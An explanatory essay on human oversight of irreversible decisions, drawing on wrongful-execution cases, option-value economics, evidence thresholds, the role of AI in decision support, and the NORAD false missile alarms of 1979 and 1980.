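# Human judgement and oversight of decisions that cannot be undone

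## What makes an error irreversible, and how people guard against one

Some decisions cannot be undone, such as executing a prisoner, withdrawing life support, launching a missile, deleting the only copy of a database, or publishing the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone can then copy). People who design procedures for these decisions rely on a fairly small set of precautions, including waiting periods and second signatures. AI systems increasingly take part in such decisions.

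In 1992 a Texas court convicted Cameron Todd Willingham of setting the 1991 house fire that killed his three daughters. The state executed him on 17 February 2004. Less than eight months later it released Ernest Ray Willis, who had been sent to death row for a fire that killed two women. According to *Improving forensics to end injustice* (2008), by the Innocence Project, a panel of five arson experts later compared the cases and found that the forensic evidence was the same in both, that all of the state's interpretations of it were scientifically invalid, and that neither fire was arson. The Innocence Project campaigns for people it believes were wrongly convicted, and other experts were more cautious. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Texas Forensic Science Commission Closes Case of Possible Innocence*, they thought investigators should have called the cause of the Willingham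 fire "undetermined". Discrediting the evidence of arson does not prove that a fire was an accident. The report of the state's own inquiry, the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *In the matter of Cameron Todd Willingham* (2010), explicitly declined to comment on guilt or innocence.

If Willingham was innocent, no appeal can free him now that he has been executed, and any compensation could go only to his relatives. The closest thing to a correction was a change in how Texas investigates fires. The Texas Tribune's *Texas panel examines arson investigation practices* (2011) describes a draft report with recommendations for investigators, lawyers and judges, written while officials were still disputing the commission's authority to look into Willingham's case. Later that year the state fire marshal's office agreed to review old arson rulings. Those measures may help people still in prison.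 The error in Willis's case was partly corrected when a judge ordered the state to free or retry him and prosecutors dropped the charges. Nobody could give back his time in prison, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *117th Innocent Person Freed From Death Row* reports the district attorney's regret over "so many lost years".

### A matter of degree

An irreversible error is a mistaken decision whose main harm nobody can repair once the decision has been carried out. The definition specifies the main harm because every loss is irreversible in some sense, since time runs only one way, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Nobody can recover an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work, or regrow a wisdom tooth, but few people would want formal safeguards against such losses. Sunstein suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum, based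 on how serious an effect is and what it would cost to reverse. For the designer of a decision process, the relevant questions are what the error destroys, what repair would cost, and how long repair stays possible.

Money can make up for a financial loss, but it cannot replace a life, a species or a friendship. Sunstein calls these incommensurable with money because people do not value them on the same scale, even when a court has to put a figure on them. Compensation is therefore different from restoration, which is demanding, as examples from software show. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that can do things themselves, such as run commands or send messages. It sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the mistake must be able to put that state back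 without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A public message fails the last condition even after its author deletes it, because its readers remember it. Published model weights also fail it once other people have copies. Restoration can also cause damage. In one of the paper's database tests, removing a table that the agent had added made everything look exactly as before, but also deleted a row added since.

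Digital acts can also have consequences outside the computer. *Metis AI* (2026) describes keystrokes whose legal, financial or reputational effects spread through institutions and remain whatever happens to the file. The paper concludes that maximising expected utility is the wrong method for such acts. That seems too strong, because the theory of irreversible investment it cites is itself based on expected value and takes into account the loss of the chance to change course.

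Whether an error is irreversible depends partly on how long the people affected can wait for it to be repaired. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, analysed 91 articles and found "irreversible" used in two senses. Some changes, such as extinction, are irreversible because no technique can undo them. Others are irreversible relative to a time scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses the term when natural recovery takes substantially longer than the period of interest. Only about a quarter of the articles defined the term, which is a problem because a change that is reversible over a thousand years is permanent for everyone now alive. Similarly, if engineers need six months to rebuild a database, the loss is irreversible for a hospital that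 needs the records tonight.

The time to repair an error can also run out. If a company keeps its backups for thirty days, a mistaken deletion becomes permanent after that unless someone restores the data in time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automating software security, treats reversibility as the most important single criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost", which in this example is possible only until the backup expires.

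### Errors of action and errors of inaction

A wrongful action, or false positive, is acting when one should not have, and a wrongful inaction, or false negative, is failing to act when one should have. Both are judged by the actual facts, so careful people with good but misleading evidence can still commit either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that helps doctors look for bleeding on a head scan. The risks listed in the paper include missed findings and delayed diagnosis, which are wrongful inactions, and unnecessary treatment, which is a wrongful action.

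People tend to see acting as irreversible and holding back as cautious, which is often right because someone who holds back today can still act tomorrow. But holding back is also irreversible when the chance to act disappears.

| Decision | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction | Can acting later put the inaction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing on a reported attacker | The report was false | The attack was real and went unanswered | Often not |
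| Operating on a suspected cancer | The tissue was healthy | The tumour goes on growing | Only until it spreads |
| Withdrawing life support | The patient would have recovered | Treatment continues with no prospect of recovery | Yes, but the suffering in between remains |
| Executing a prisoner | The prisoner was innocent | The state spares someone whom its law would have it execute | Yes |
| Deleting the only copy of a database | Someone needed the data | Data that should have gone remains | Usually, unless a thief copies it first |
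| Publishing a model's weights | The model makes serious harm easier | Researchers go without a useful tool | Yes, apart from the lost time |

Sunstein makes the same point about the environment, writing of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Waiting for better climate science lets greenhouse gases accumulate, but acting at once commits capital that nobody can recover and may push countries towards nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. The value of keeping a choice open, which economists call option value, can therefore favour early or late action. A rule such as "when in doubt, do nothing" is safe only if somebody has checked what would be lost by doing nothing.

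### Four stages and five safeguards

A decision can be divided into four stages: gathering the evidence, judging what it means, authorising the act, and carrying it out. In the Willingham case, investigators examined the remains of a house; experts and then a jury concluded that the fire was arson and that he had set it; the courts imposed the sentence and let the execution date stand; and prison staff gave the injection. If the panel was right, the decisive mistake was misreading the burn marks, years before anyone set a date. Everyone who acted later could do their own job correctly and still help carry that mistake through to the execution.

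Designers guard against irreversible errors mainly through delay, a higher standard of evidence, redundancy, a veto and monitoring. These safeguards work at different stages.

There is usually a delay between authorising an irreversible act and carrying it out. The delay doesn't settle who is right, but it keeps correction possible. Texas Public Radio's *Legal battle continues for death row inmate Robert Roberson* (2026) reports that Roberson's execution was stopped less than two hours before it was due in October 2024, and that the state's highest criminal court stepped in again before a second date a year later. His lawyers are still contesting the medical testimony behind his conviction. The same court halted Melissa Lucio's execution in 2022, two days before it was due. Her trial judge has since found her innocent, but CBS News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman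 on death row* reports that the appeals court has rejected that finding, with four judges dissenting. Because she was not executed, her lawyers can still pursue her case, and they plan to go to the federal courts.

A higher standard of evidence changes the judgement by requiring a stronger case for acting than an ordinary decision would need. If the evidence stays the same, this reduces wrongful actions but increases wrongful inactions. Better evidence can reduce both.

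Redundancy means using more people, instruments or procedures than the task strictly needs, so that one can catch another's failure. If two officers must agree before a launch, both would have to believe a false alarm to act on it, but one mistaken refusal leaves a real attack unanswered. If either officer can launch alone, the risks are reversed. Extra checks help little if a shared weakness can make them all fail, which engineers call common-cause failure. For example, every court that reviews a conviction may rely on the same fire report.

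A veto lets one person stop the act without persuading the others. It belongs at the authorising stage or just after, and its value depends on how much information and time its holder has.

Monitoring, which means watching a process and its effects so as to step in when something goes wrong, is the safeguard that irreversibility weakens most. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the irreversible step as instantaneous and assumes that its rate depends only on which actions are open to the AI agent. If that rate is a constant λ per year, the chance of at least one such step in T years is 1 − e^(−λT), which is about 9.5 per cent for a rate of one per cent a year over ten years. Under these assumptions, adding monitors or making them more alert does not change the chance, but a delay helps because it gives people time to interrupt the step.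 The assumption about the rate will not always hold, since a technician who spots a faulty sensor an hour before a launch has lowered the rate. Monitoring can therefore prevent an irreversible act if it covers the evidence and judgement that precede the act, but not if it begins only with the act itself.

An irreversible error can still teach people something for next time. In most kinds of work, people improve by making mistakes, noticing them and adjusting, but this works only when errors are frequent, visible and do little harm. Suppose a process makes 50 decisions a year and one decision in 1,000 is a fatal mistake. The chance of ten years without an error is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. For a process ten times as safe, the chance is about 95 per cent, so a decade without errors does little to distinguish the two. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error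 rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 decisions without a mistake, or sixty years at this pace. Even that assumes that somebody notices every mistake, and an execution removes the person with the most reason to keep looking for one. People can also learn from near misses, which are errors that someone caught or that luck made harmless, without waiting for a loss that cannot be repaired.

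### Where the AI stands in the decision

AI can be used at any of the four stages, and it can lower or raise the rate of error. A program does not tire, so it may find a bleed that a doctor misses at four in the morning. It may also cause the same error throughout a hospital on the same day. Its effect depends largely on what the people working with it still do.

The most familiar arrangement is decision support, in which the AI informs or recommends and a person decides. It might tell an engineer that a database looks unused, and the engineer then checks and decides whether to delete it. Under an approval arrangement, the AI prepares the deletion itself, and the person's only role is to approve it before it runs. Under supervision, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt. This is monitoring, and it has the weakness already described, that a deletion may finish before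 the engineer has read the message about it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is too short, a person cannot review and approve each action, even if the organisation claims otherwise. The designer then has to slow the action down, let the system act without case-by-case approval, or not use the system for that job.

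Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. They say the overseer needs the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it. They distinguish real-time oversight, such as correcting one patient's report before anyone acts on it, from systemic oversight, such as noticing over some weeks that a program is getting worse and retraining it. Both are useful, but when the harm is irreversible, systemic oversight comes too late for the patients whose results revealed the fault.

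One human weakness that affects all these arrangements is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, over other available evidence. For example, a radiologist may notice a faint shadow on a scan but pass the scan as clear because the program flagged nothing. She has the evidence and authority to decide otherwise, but the decision is in effect automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should presume that the decisions are automated and oversee them accordingly.

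Deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability through reliance on a machine, develops more slowly than automation bias. A radiologist who has let a program find bleeds for ten years may be unable to find one herself when it breaks down. Telling her to trust the program less would help with automation bias but would not restore her skill. A hospital that counts on her as its backup may not discover the loss until it needs her.

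## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Delaying a decision keeps correction possible but leaves somebody worse off, so a designer needs a way to tell when delay is worthwhile. The basic argument comes from economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a society should go ahead with a development that it could never reverse, and the French economist Claude Henry published the same result that year. In their example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and they do not yet know what each choice is worth. If they keep the forest, they can still log it next year, but logging it now is irreversible. When better information is on its way, keeping the option to log later has a value that a plain comparison of expected gains leaves out.

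### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible act gains 100 if the case for it is true, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses 120 if the case is false. Not acting gains and loses nothing. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, so someone who compares the two expected values will act. But suppose we will learn next month whether the case is true. Anyone who waits will act only if it is, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The difference of 48 is the option value of waiting, and it equals the expected loss that waiting avoids (0.4 × 120). Waiting is better as long as the delay itself loses less than 48.

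Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Option value is the expected value of the best choice made after learning, minus the value of the best choice made on today's expectations:

E[max(act, hold back)] − max(E[act], E[hold back])

The value of learning the truth before acting can never be negative, because someone who learns it can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a gambler who cares only about average winnings should wait.

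The argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, an irreversible alternative, and some prospect of learning more. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the same conditions. In practice, the prospect of learning is the easiest to take for granted. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime. If the news in the example has only a one-in-four chance of arriving, and the act remains available either way, waiting is worth at most a quarter of 48, or 12.

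Imperfect information is also worth less than knowing the truth. Suppose a test result will arrive next month, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time, whether acting would turn out well or badly. Acting only on a favourable result is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 120 = 38.4, which is 26.4 more than acting at once. If the test is right less than about 56 per cent of the time, acting would still look better than holding back even after an unfavourable result, so the test is worth nothing and a committee has no reason to wait for it.

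### Where the effect weakens or reverses

The prospect of learning more can favour holding back from an irreversible decision, which economists call the irreversibility effect. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) examines when this effect holds. It holds for all-or-nothing choices, meaning that someone who would wait when expecting a little information would also wait when expecting more. Executions and missile launches are choices of this kind, provided that it is still possible to act after waiting.

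When the question is how much to do now, expecting to learn more later can justify doing either less or more, depending on the problem. In one of Epstein's models, a planner can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more she expects to learn before the second round, the less she paves in the first. In another model, a person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and will learn something about the return on later savings before making the second decision. Money spent cannot be recovered, which is a reason to save more until the information arrives, but better information also improves the person's prospects, which is a reason to spend more today. The overall effect depends on α, a measure of how strongly the person dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. The prospect of better information makes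 them save more if α is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar limit for a product whose use may cause damage later. The prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if the decision maker's prudence (how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them set something aside) is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the kind of preferences in Epstein's savings model, this is the same condition, α below 1. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. So a designer can rely on the simple argument when deciding whether to delete a database, but should be more careful when deciding how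 fast to use up a stock of something.

Irreversibility can also be a reason both to act now and to wait. With greenhouse gases, the pollution may be impossible to reverse and the money spent on controls impossible to recover. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that the prospect of learning more is then a reason both to emit less today and to spend less on controls. Choosing between them requires comparing the sizes of the two losses, since both may be irreversible.

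The chance to act may disappear before the news arrives. In the worked example, waiting is then worth 60 times the probability that the chance survives, which is more than the 12 from acting now as long as the risk of losing the chance is below 80 per cent. But if a mistaken act would lose only 25 instead of 120, acting now would be worth 50, and waiting would be worse once that risk passed one in six. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a mistaken act would do great harm and the opportunity is likely to last.

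Information needed for a decision often arrives only if someone acts. Arrow and Fisher, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*, assumed instead that it would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But a new drug's rare side effects, for example, are discovered only when people take it. In such cases the designer learns nothing from a full delay, and has to look for a small or reversible way of acting that will provide the information.

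### The quarrel over precaution

Many laws and treaties handle these problems with a precautionary principle. The weak version, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, found in the Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued at a meeting in 1998, puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a potentially harmful activity.

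Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version, which forbids any plausible risk of serious harm, rules out every course of action, including doing nothing. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to more than a hundred lives annually. But spending makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. The most pessimistic estimate he cites is one death for every $7 million spent on regulation, which would mean nearly thirty deaths a year from the arsenic rule. Sunstein does not endorse that figure, and he acknowledges that researchers dispute the link. He argues that the strong version would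 rule out both the old limit and the new one, because each carries a plausible risk of serious harm.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has attacked a version of the principle that few people hold. On Sachs's account, the principle sets a default that evidence can overcome. For example, a firm may not store hazardous waste until it shows that it meets set standards for construction, monitoring and emergency response. Nobody has to prove that the risk is zero. Legislators decide how much proof is enough, and the default can be a warning or a partial restriction instead of a ban. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews new drugs this way, and does approve some.

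Other defences of the precautionary principle are weaker. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, considers applying the principle only to risks supported by a minimum of evidence. This fails because the harms of a precaution can meet the same minimum. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit the principle to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution costs very little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. That avoids the contradiction, but almost any sensible rule would recommend the precaution in such a case. Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, meaning that the precaution should match the risk, though he says that earlier writers left the idea too vague to solve the problem.

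Sachs is more persuasive about paralysis, since agencies that work under such defaults do reach decisions. But his version doesn't remove the trade-off Sunstein describes, because whoever sets the standard of proof still has to weigh the patients a bad drug would harm against those waiting for a good one. For irreversible decisions, his most useful argument is about incentives. A firm that cannot sell a chemical until it has studied the risks has a reason to pay for the study, which might otherwise never be done. This works only if the party with the burden of proof can get the evidence. A convicted prisoner who has to prove his innocence may have no access to the laboratory samples that would show it.

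In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes a precautionary principle under which regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. This principle turns Arrow and Fisher's argument into a rule and depends on the same conditions.

### From the argument to a procedure

Before a committee debates whether to wait, somebody should write down what it would learn by waiting, when the answer would arrive, what harm the delay would do and who would suffer it. In the worked example, if each week of delay loses 6, waiting for conclusive news is worthwhile only if it arrives within eight weeks. They should also write down what happens if no answer has come by then, or the committee may keep postponing the decision without ever having chosen to refuse. Similarly, the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to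 describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and Sunstein notes that courts have insisted that agencies do this before they make the commitments.

When only acting will produce the information, the natural method is to split the act into stages. Suppose that in the worked example nobody can learn anything by waiting, but doing a tenth of the act would reveal the truth. The first tenth has an expected value of 1.2. There is a 0.6 probability that it goes well and the remaining nine tenths gain 90, which adds 54. The total is 55.2, against 12 for doing everything at once. Drug companies work in roughly this way, giving a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, and often to thousands before they ask for approval. Judges also do this when they decide a case on its particular facts and leave the wider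 question open, though Sunstein observes that other people then bear the burden of the unsettled law.

Acting in stages can fail in several ways. Some acts, such as an execution, cannot be done in part. A small stage may also cause the whole harm, as when a developer gives a model's weights to ten outsiders and one of them posts a copy online. And each stage has to wait for the results of the one before. If a side effect takes two years to appear, a company that starts the next stage after six months will do so without knowing about it.

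A recall period is time between a decision and its effect in which someone can reverse the decision. Under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, a terminally ill patient normally has to ask a doctor twice for lethal medication, at least fifteen days apart. Since 2020 the law has exempted patients who are likely to die within the fifteen days, because making them wait would in effect refuse their request. Software can offer a recall period by hiding a deleted file for some weeks before erasing it. A recall period is useful only if something can change during it, such as the patient reconsidering or a new witness coming forward. If nobody is looking for new evidence and nobody has the power to act on it, the organisation takes on the burden of a delay with very little benefit.

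Sometimes a reversible act can achieve most of what an irreversible one would. A court that cannot yet decide whether a building project is lawful may issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops the work while the case goes on. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this general approach as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people gather information. The builder bears much of that expense, which is one reason courts require a likelihood of irreparable harm before they grant such an order. A developer unsure about an AI model's dangers can run it on its own servers and let people use it over the internet. If the model proves dangerous, the developer can cut off access but cannot undo what users have already done. In climate policy, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a 1996 modelling paper, suggests that a temporary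 carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

### Urgency that a process creates for itself

Organisations can create their own reasons not to wait. In 2017 Arkansas scheduled eight executions within eleven days because its supply of midazolam, a sedative used in lethal injections, was about to expire. It carried out four, and courts halted the others. The expiry date had no bearing on whether any of the men was guilty or deserved to die, but it gave the state a reason to hurry, which left lawyers and judges less time to examine each case.

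An early promise can have the same effect. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), which Sunstein cites, a federal appeals court ruled that officials had assessed the environmental effects of a Native American tribe's whaling plan too late, because they had already signed an agreement to support it. If the assessment had given them a reason to withdraw their support, they would have had to break their word to do so.

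A reviewer can test a deadline by asking what would happen outside the organisation if it passed. A tumour may spread, or a thief may copy the data. If the only consequence is that a warrant would lapse or a budget would close, the organisation can usually move the date, and its inconvenience should count for less than a lost life. Someone with no stake in going ahead should estimate the harm from waiting, since people who want the act have a reason to overstate it. Some deadlines are real but result from an earlier choice. A president told of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide, partly because planners chose long before to keep land-based missiles ready to fire before an attack could destroy them.

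## Setting how much evidence an irreversible act requires

When waiting has nothing more to offer, or the time for it has run out, somebody has to decide on the evidence at hand. How strong that evidence must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the case for acting is true, H the net harm of wrongful action and B the net harm of wrongful inaction. Acting carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × H, and holding back carries one of p × B. Acting is therefore better when

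p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If a mistaken action is nine times as bad as a mistaken inaction, it is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. In the earlier example about waiting, a mistaken action lost 120 and a mistaken inaction gave up 100, so the threshold was about 0.55, and acting at a probability of 0.6 was just worthwhile for someone who could not wait.

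The harms are "net" because they count only the difference that the choice makes. The harm of not operating on a tumour is the part of the disease that surgery would have prevented. Similarly, a country that launches its missiles on warning of an attack does not stop the missiles already coming towards it, so B is only what the country loses by retaliating later with the weapons that survive. That loss may be fairly small if the country has submarines at sea. Including the destruction of its cities in B would set the threshold much too low.

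### The threshold in court and in medicine

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, his rule is to convict when P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di). Here Di measures how bad a wrongful conviction is, and Dg how bad it is to let someone guilty go free. The rule gives the same threshold as the formula above, with the top and bottom of the fraction divided by H.

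Judges avoid defining "reasonable doubt", but as Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out, they readily endorse a ratio between wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions. The usual ratio comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91 per cent. Connolly (1987), in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*, models jurors who each have their own standard of reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is only twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict at any probability above 67 per cent, so two juries can agree about the evidence and still return different verdicts.

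Blackstone's ratio could also describe how many errors of each kind a court makes, but a threshold based on the ratio does not necessarily produce errors in that proportion. Suppose a court tries 100 people, each 95 per cent likely to be guilty on the evidence. With a threshold of 91 per cent, it convicts them all, including five innocent people on average, and acquits no one who is guilty. The threshold sets only the minimum probability of guilt needed to convict, and the number of errors also depends on the cases the court hears.

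The formula can also be run backwards. With a threshold of 0.91, about one in eleven people convicted on evidence that only just meets it will be innocent. Anyone who would tolerate no more than one innocent person in a thousand for executions must believe either that executing an innocent person is 999 times as bad as wrongly sparing a guilty one, or that the court should use a different rule.

In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer worked out the same threshold for treating a patient. Their *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between. Suppose wrongful treatment is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, so that treatment is justified only when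 the probability of disease is above 90 per cent. If a harmless test is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the patient is ill, testing is worthwhile only when the probability is between about 69 and 97 per cent. Outside that range, no test result would move the probability across the 90 per cent threshold and change the decision. The range is narrower if the test carries a risk.

A National Academies text gives the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. Many doctors would consider this difference too small to justify the test, and they are right if they would treat at any probability above 0.5. But if the treatment is an irreversible operation with a threshold of 0.9, the result would determine whether to operate.

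### When people dispute the harms

Two members of a committee may agree on the evidence but disagree about the harms. If one thinks wrongful action is three times as bad as wrongful inaction, her threshold for acting is a 0.75 probability that action is right. If the other thinks it is 99 times as bad, his threshold is 0.99. They would decide differently only if the probability lies between these thresholds, so otherwise they don't need to settle the argument. Even when it does, better evidence may be easier to get than agreement on values. An organisation that makes many such decisions can also fix the ratio of harms before anyone knows whose case it will affect.

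Some critics reject the whole approach. *Decision Theory and Standards of Proof* (1981) describes the dispute between Kaplan and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe over mathematics in criminal trials. Opponents argued that such techniques mislead more than they help and that numerical precision conflicts with values the legal system embodies. This is a serious objection to asking jurors for a percentage, since they have no reliable way to produce one. It is a weaker objection to a designer using the formula to work out what a proposed standard implies about the two harms.

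The formula also fails if people treat a harm as unbounded. If H is infinite and B is finite, the threshold is 1 and no evidence is enough. If both are infinite, H / (H + B) is undefined. In practice people often treat only the mistake they fear most as infinitely bad, which decides the matter before anyone looks at the evidence. To get an answer, they have to compare the two harms on some finite scale, such as the number of people likely to die.

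### Why an accurate alarm can be weak evidence

The threshold applies to the probability that the case for acting is true, which people easily confuse with the accuracy of the instrument that reports it. Suppose an attack begins on average once in a million hours (about 114 years), and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. Over 100 million hours, the sensor would detect about 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 1 per cent chance of attack, because attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber them even with a very good sensor.

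The likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) describes as the strength of information in supporting one hypothesis over another, makes the calculation shorter. An alarm is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900, times as likely in an hour with an attack as in an hour without one. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the alarm (1 to 999,999) by 9,900 gives odds of about 1 to 101 afterwards. If a second sensor with the same accuracy also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, multiplying by 9,900 again gives odds of about 98 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent.

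For a given base rate, the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach is H/B multiplied by the odds against an attack before any alarm. With a base rate of one in a million, this gives:

| How bad wrongful action is, compared with wrongful inaction | Decision threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Independent alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 1 million | 2 |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | 9 million | 2 |
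| 99 times as bad | 99% | 99 million | 3 |
| 999 times as bad | 99.9% | 999 million | 3 |

Two alarms together have a likelihood ratio of about 98 million, which falls just short when wrongful action is 99 times as bad.

The absence of a second alarm is also evidence. If the first sensor gives an alarm but the second detects nothing, even though it is working and could see any missiles by then, the chance of attack falls from about one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

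All of this depends on the base rate, which nobody can measure for an attack that has never happened. The base rate also changes with events. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 hours, a single alarm from the same sensor would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack. People therefore have the most reason to believe an alarm when tension is high, which is also when believing a false one would be most dangerous.

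### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The American warning system applied this reasoning by looking for two different physical signs of an attack, an approach the military calls dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated that year's alarms, describes the approach. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground-based radars then track the missile itself.

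Few natural events look like a missile to both infrared sensors and radar, because the two detect different physical signs. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but the moon does not look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can look like one, but it does not produce a missile track on radar. Both kinds of sensor still depended on shared computers and communication lines, where the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose.

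Confirmation also takes time. A land-based missile needed about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and the radars would detect it several minutes after the satellites did. Missiles from submarines could arrive much sooner and destroy many of the sensors and command posts.

Officers dealt with possible attacks in stages, by conference call. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls from January 1979 to June 1980, mostly about heat sources and other plainly harmless events, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior officers. The last stage, a "missile attack conference" with the president, had never taken place. The people on duty were therefore handling a possible threat about twice a week, and none of these threats was an attack.

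### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, and of other American command posts. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, enclosed an account for President Carter by Harold Brown, the defence secretary. According to Brown, NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and its staff could not immediately tell that they were false. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. Within a minute they noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that they conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

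Other accounts differ. According to a National Security Archive summary of declassified documents, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way. Ten fighter aircraft took off, and the president's flying command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

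It probably also helped that an attack was unlikely to begin with. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, relations with the Soviet Union were calm enough that people doubted the warning from the start.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) says the simulated attack came from software being used to test a computer and passed into the live display for unexplained reasons. It calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had meanwhile assured Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible, but those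 restrictions did nothing to prevent a different fault.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The fault first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody took alert action. On 3 June, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report by Brown to Carter, the screen showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, but a few minutes later it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the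 first false reading, the Pentagon's screen began to show missiles too, and it later listed 220 as having already landed.

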